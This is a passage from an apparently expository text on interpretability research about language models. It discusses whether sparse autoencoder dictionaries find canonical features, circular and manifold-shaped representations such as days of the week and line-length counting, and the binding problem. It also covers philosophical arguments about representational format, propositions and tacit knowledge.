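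Researchers also choose how many entries a dictionary has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be divided further.

A dictionary's completeness can be tested by adding features from a larger dictionary to it. Adding a feature improves the reconstruction if the smaller dictionary was missing that information, and worsens it if the dictionary already had it, because the information is then counted twice. For GPT-2, 657 of the features in a dictionary of 1,536, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

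To test whether features could be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts with labels such as "scientist", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". When GPT-4o-mini was given only the labels of the parts, it picked the right feature out of five in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55.47 per cent of the variation among the original directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein direction may not be captured by its parts.

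Larger dictionaries may even combine features that smaller ones keep separate. With three colours and three shapes, six entries can describe any coloured shape, using two entries each time. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one entry per description, so the preference for short sums favours it. Smith points out that, in the extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every example in the data, which would explain nothing.

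Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that basic features exist. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions, which they call atoms, from a fixed set. They then prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, this set is nearly the only efficient one. Any smaller set that describes the activity exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

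Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the pair. The word is useful until they see a tree by itself and have to describe it as the pair without the pavement. A single "blue square" direction also fixes the strength of "blue" relative to "square", so it can't reproduce activity in which the two vary separately. The nine-entry dictionary is therefore exact only if colours and shapes are simply present or absent, or if their strengths always vary together. Whether combined entries are a serious problem depends partly on how much the strengths vary in real networks.

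Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a larger dictionary should keep the most common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-direction dictionary had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for a standard statistical method. Some broad features, such as the one for words beginning with "a", grew weaker in medium-sized dictionaries as narrower features took over, but returned in the largest. This pattern disappeared when the researchers allowed more features to be active at once in the smaller dictionaries.

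These results weaken the case that dictionary features are arbitrary. But the proof assumes that atoms exist, and the experiments studied finished text embeddings, whereas Leask and colleagues studied a middle layer of a model that generates text. Also, while 70 per cent of features persisted across dictionary sizes, the other 30 per cent had no match in at least one size. The evidence is stronger for a feature that persists across sizes, seeds and data sets than for one that appears in a single dictionary, but persistence does not show that the model uses the feature.

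### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as explanations of features from trained models. Like a probe, a dictionary for an untrained network can pick up patterns that come from the text rather than from training.

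Defenders can reply that explanation scores are the wrong test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2, features could still score highly on explanation, but few reappeared across seeds. Their stability measure therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one where explanation scores did not, which is a good reason to report both. The result also means that a convincing label and a set of matching examples, often the only evidence given for a feature, are weak evidence that a trained network represents what the label describes.

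### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties don't fit along a single direction. Days of the week repeat in a cycle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels, Liao and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days and the months each in a circle.

We can draw such a circle by placing the seven days at equal angles, about 51 degrees apart:

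| Day | Across | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | -0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | -0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | -0.90 | -0.43 |
| Saturday | -0.22 | -0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | -0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Identifying any of these days also requires the second coordinate, just as identifying the direction of a reach requires more than one tuned neuron.

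The two-unit layer also has two dimensions, but number and tense vary independently in it, so it makes sense to treat them as two features. The coordinates of a point on a circle don't vary independently, because once we know one, the other has at most two possible values. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split either into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

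Arithmetic with days also differs from adding a direction. A network can move forward two days by rotating the point 103 degrees. The step from Monday to Wednesday is (-1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Thursday gives (-2.12, 1.40), which is far from Saturday, the correct answer, and about two and a half times as far from the centre as any day.

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and plotting the activity that each group reconstructed. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Replacing the activity in the circle's plane with the activity for another day shifted the models towards the answer for that day, so the plane meets the use condition for these questions. A single direction within the plane may be part of the vehicle, but we have no grounds for saying that it represents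 "the day" by itself.

### A curve for the length of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced a longer computation in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break a line in text with a fixed width. The model receives tokens of different lengths and has no direct view of the page, so it has to work out how much room is left:

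1. Attention heads in the earliest layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to estimate the number of characters so far.
2. The model places this count on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. A separate direction for every possible count would take up too much space, while a single straight direction would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. The curve is a compromise between the two.
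3. The model places the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve.
4. Other attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that they respond strongly when the count is a certain distance short of the width. Different heads respond at different distances, and together they give a finer estimate of the space left.
5. The model holds the space left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

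The rotation is easier to see on a simpler curve. Suppose the count and the width both lie on a unit circle, with 4 degrees for each character. A count of 35 is at 140 degrees and a width of 40 is at 160. If a head rotates the count forward by 20 degrees, the two points coincide and their dot product is 1. A count of 25 rotates to 120 degrees, and the dot product drops to cos 40°, or about 0.77. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain. If the next word is "yesterday", the model should break the line, because nine letters won't fit in that space.

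A dictionary for the layer contained about ten features for the count, each active over a stretch of the curve and overlapping with its neighbours. A researcher who looked at only one would find, for example, a detector for lines that are roughly half full. That label might be accurate, but it wouldn't reveal that the features form an ordered series, or that the model compares the whole series with another curve. Each feature carries some information about the count, but position on the curve explains the line break.

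### How a group of features can recover a shape

A manifold is a curve or surface on which activity lies as a property varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences in which only one property changed, such as a temperature, an age, a day or a colour, and plotted the activity from layer 19. The activity formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. Moving the activity gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster gradually changed the model's output, so the shape affected what later layers computed.

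An autoencoder can describe a circle of days using a small, fixed set of directions that spans the circle's plane, with coefficients that change smoothly from day to day. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. It can also use a separate direction for each stretch of the circle, such as one for Monday and another for Tuesday, which they call tiling. Real dictionaries often mixed the two, with many overlapping features for one shape, a pattern the researchers call dilution. Dilution makes the shape hard to see from any one feature, even if the dictionary reconstructs the activity well.

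They examined the difference on artificial data whose shapes they knew in advance. The data combined several shapes in a 128-dimensional space, and the autoencoder's dictionary had 512 entries. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four features at a time. Unrelated shapes had to share features when it used fewer, and many redundant features responded to the same point when it used more.

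Even when no single feature revealed a shape, the researchers could often recover it from a group. They recorded only whether each feature was on or off, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It gives a pattern of on and off states s the probability

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often feature i is on, and the second sum runs over pairs of features. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Features that capture a shape together have positive couplings, while features that tile it often have negative ones, because a day can't be both Monday and Thursday. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two features belong to the same shape.

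In the artificial data, the groups this method found matched the true shapes, and summing each group's directions, weighted by their coefficients, reproduced the original curves and surfaces. A group can do this because the angles between its directions contain information that the labels omit. On the circle of days, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and those for days two apart have a cosine of -0.22. These angles encode the order of the days, which a reader can get from the labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" only by already knowing the calendar.

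Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds also explain why dictionaries vary with the seed, since there are many ways to tile the same curve. Steering with one feature may fail because it pushes the activity off the curve. They caution that the method is less reliable when features respond to several properties at once, and that grouping features after training may be the best option only until better tools exist.

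### Why larger dictionaries may not be enough

If a dictionary approximates a curve with straight pieces, adding more pieces should improve the fit. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied how quickly it improves. They analysed 844 existing autoencoders for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and used this law for the reconstruction error:

L = A n^(-α) + B

The dictionary has n entries, and α determines how fast the error falls as n grows. Doubling the dictionary removes about 7 per cent of the reducible error if α is 0.1, and about 13 per cent if α is 0.2. B is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. All three constants also depend on how many features may be active at once.

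Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of the activity in each layer, including its curvature and its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a point can move while staying on the shape. These measurements predicted how fast the error fell in each layer and explained differences that depth alone could not reliably explain.

Curvature and dimension vary together in real models, so the researchers also built 150 artificial shapes to vary each separately. Intrinsic dimension controlled how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature controlled how much error remained at the largest size they trained. The evidence for a permanent limit in Gemma is weaker, because most layers had too few dictionary sizes for the researchers to estimate B. B followed the predicted pattern at the six layers where they could.

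These results can't establish what any feature represents, because reconstruction error doesn't measure meaning. But they do undermine the inference that a network represents twice as many things when its dictionary doubles in size. The new entries may stand for new properties, or they may divide a curve that the old entries already covered into finer pieces, and a researcher can't tell which without looking at the shape the features form.

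### Which property belongs to which object

Even a perfect list of features can leave out how they go together. Consider a picture of a red square and a blue circle, and another of a blue square and a red circle:

| Picture | Red | Blue | Square | Circle | Red square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

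The first four features are the same for both pictures. A network that kept only their sum would not encode the square's colour. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the task of keeping the right properties together the binding problem.

Adding a tag for each object to the same sum doesn't record which color goes with which shape. Suppose the square's properties get tag 1 and the circle's get tag 2. A red square and a blue circle give red + square + 2(tag 1) + blue + circle + 2(tag 2). A blue square and a red circle give the same sum. Multiplying each property by its tag, as in a tensor product, avoids this, as does keeping a separate sum for each object.

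Language models compute an activation vector for every token, so they can store information about different things in separate places. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach matching vectors to a thing and its property at their positions in the text. When the researchers swapped these vectors between two things, the models tended to swap the properties in their answers. A list of features for each token therefore contains more information about which property belongs to which thing than a list for the whole text, but only if it also records the matching vectors and which tokens they connect.

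Features for combinations, such as "red square", offer another solution. They quickly become numerous, since 100 adjectives and 100 nouns need 200 separate entries but 10,000 combined ones. They also make the nine-entry dictionary for coloured shapes harder to judge. "Blue square" might be an artefact of training the autoencoder to use few features at once, or it might be how the network records which shape is blue. To find out, researchers would have to test whether later layers respond to the combination in a way that "blue" and "square" together don't explain.

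The direction for "red" can still represent red, but there are limits to what that representation can explain. If a model calls the circle red when the square is red, the error may lie in how it binds colors to shapes, even though every property on the list is correct.

### Order and format

Word order raises a similar problem. Attention heads compare token vectors by their values, so without information about position, a transformer in which every token can attend to the whole sentence would compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Designers therefore supply the position as extra numbers, although models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens can also get some information about order from that restriction.

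The philosopher Colin Klein argues that the need for this step limits the formats in which transformers can represent things. A format is a way of arranging vehicles so that their arrangement carries content. Distances carry content on a map, and word order carries it in a written sentence, where it helps show who did what to whom. But in a transformer, the vectors have to encode order, and the architecture treats it like any other content. Nested phrases are harder, because a model has to fit them into vectors of a fixed size and process them in a fixed number of layers.

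A defender of structured representation in networks could reply, with van Gelder, that a vector can encode structure without having parts arranged in that structure. Readers also soon get lost in clauses inside clauses, so the limit on nesting is less of a contrast with people than it may seem. Klein's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that transformers contain something like written sentences than against the idea that they represent who did what. For a single feature, the argument implies that a content such as "dog" doesn't include a grammatical role. The role has to come from other activity, and a dictionary label doesn't show where that activity is.

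### Concepts and propositions

David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most features in published dictionaries correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But to explain what people do, we usually need propositions, such as that the bridge is closed, and people's attitudes to them. Someone who believes the bridge is closed will take another route, while someone who only hopes it is may not.

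Chalmers argues that researchers should try to find propositional attitudes in AI systems. He proposes a goal he calls thought logging, which means keeping a running record of the propositions that a system believes, wants or considers probable. A record that contained only "bridge", "closed" and "today" would fall well short of this, because it would fit a model that believed the bridge was closed, one that was considering whether it was, and one that was writing a story in which somebody says so.

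The difference matters for error because "plural" by itself is neither true nor false. When Harding traces BERT's mistake to a state for "waltzes", the error is that the state represents *this word* as a verb. The state's position in the network determines which word it is about, so a feature carries content that can be false only at a particular position, or together with whatever binds it to an object. A dictionary entry considered apart from any input represents at most a property that the network could attribute to something. Researchers can train probes to look for particular propositions, for instance by separating true statements from false ones, but they have to choose the propositions in advance.

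Someone could reject attitudes such as belief altogether and still accept this point, because saying that a layer represents "the subject is plural" doesn't imply that the model believes it.

### The computation between features

A list of features also omits what produces each feature and how it affects later computation. Smith gives the example of a feature that is active on Arabic text. It could respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it could depend on grammar as well. Both versions might be labelled "Arabic", but they would go wrong on different inputs. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" therefore explains little about how it does so.

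What a feature does can also vary with context. In one grammatical circuit in small Pythia models, Smith found features that seemed to carry information about whether a noun was singular or plural. The same features seemed to have a more specific role in the texts that activated them most strongly. A label based on those texts would have missed what the features did in the sentences he was studying. If a feature's use helps determine its content, as Harding's conditions suggest, then its label has to fit its role in the circuit as well as those texts.

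Some of a network's knowledge may never appear as a feature. Smith borrows Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A chess program could store the knight's movement rule in one place and look it up, or its circuits could produce legal knight moves without any state that stands for the rule. At some point a system has to act without consulting another representation, or it would need a rule for applying each rule.

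Smith's clearest case is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it chooses one move over another because the search found better positions far ahead, an observer can read the final choice, but perhaps no single state represents the reason for it. Similarly, Othello-GPT has directions that represent the discs on the board, but the rule that trapped discs change colour may exist only in how its layers update those directions.

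A missing entry in a feature dictionary is poor evidence that a network lacks a piece of knowledge, because the knowledge may be in its weights or in a process that takes many steps. Whether to call this representation is partly a matter of definition, and Smith notes that some people reserve the word for explicit states. Either way, someone who removed every direction related to knights from a chess network might also remove its ability to move knights, without having found a feature for the rule on how they move.
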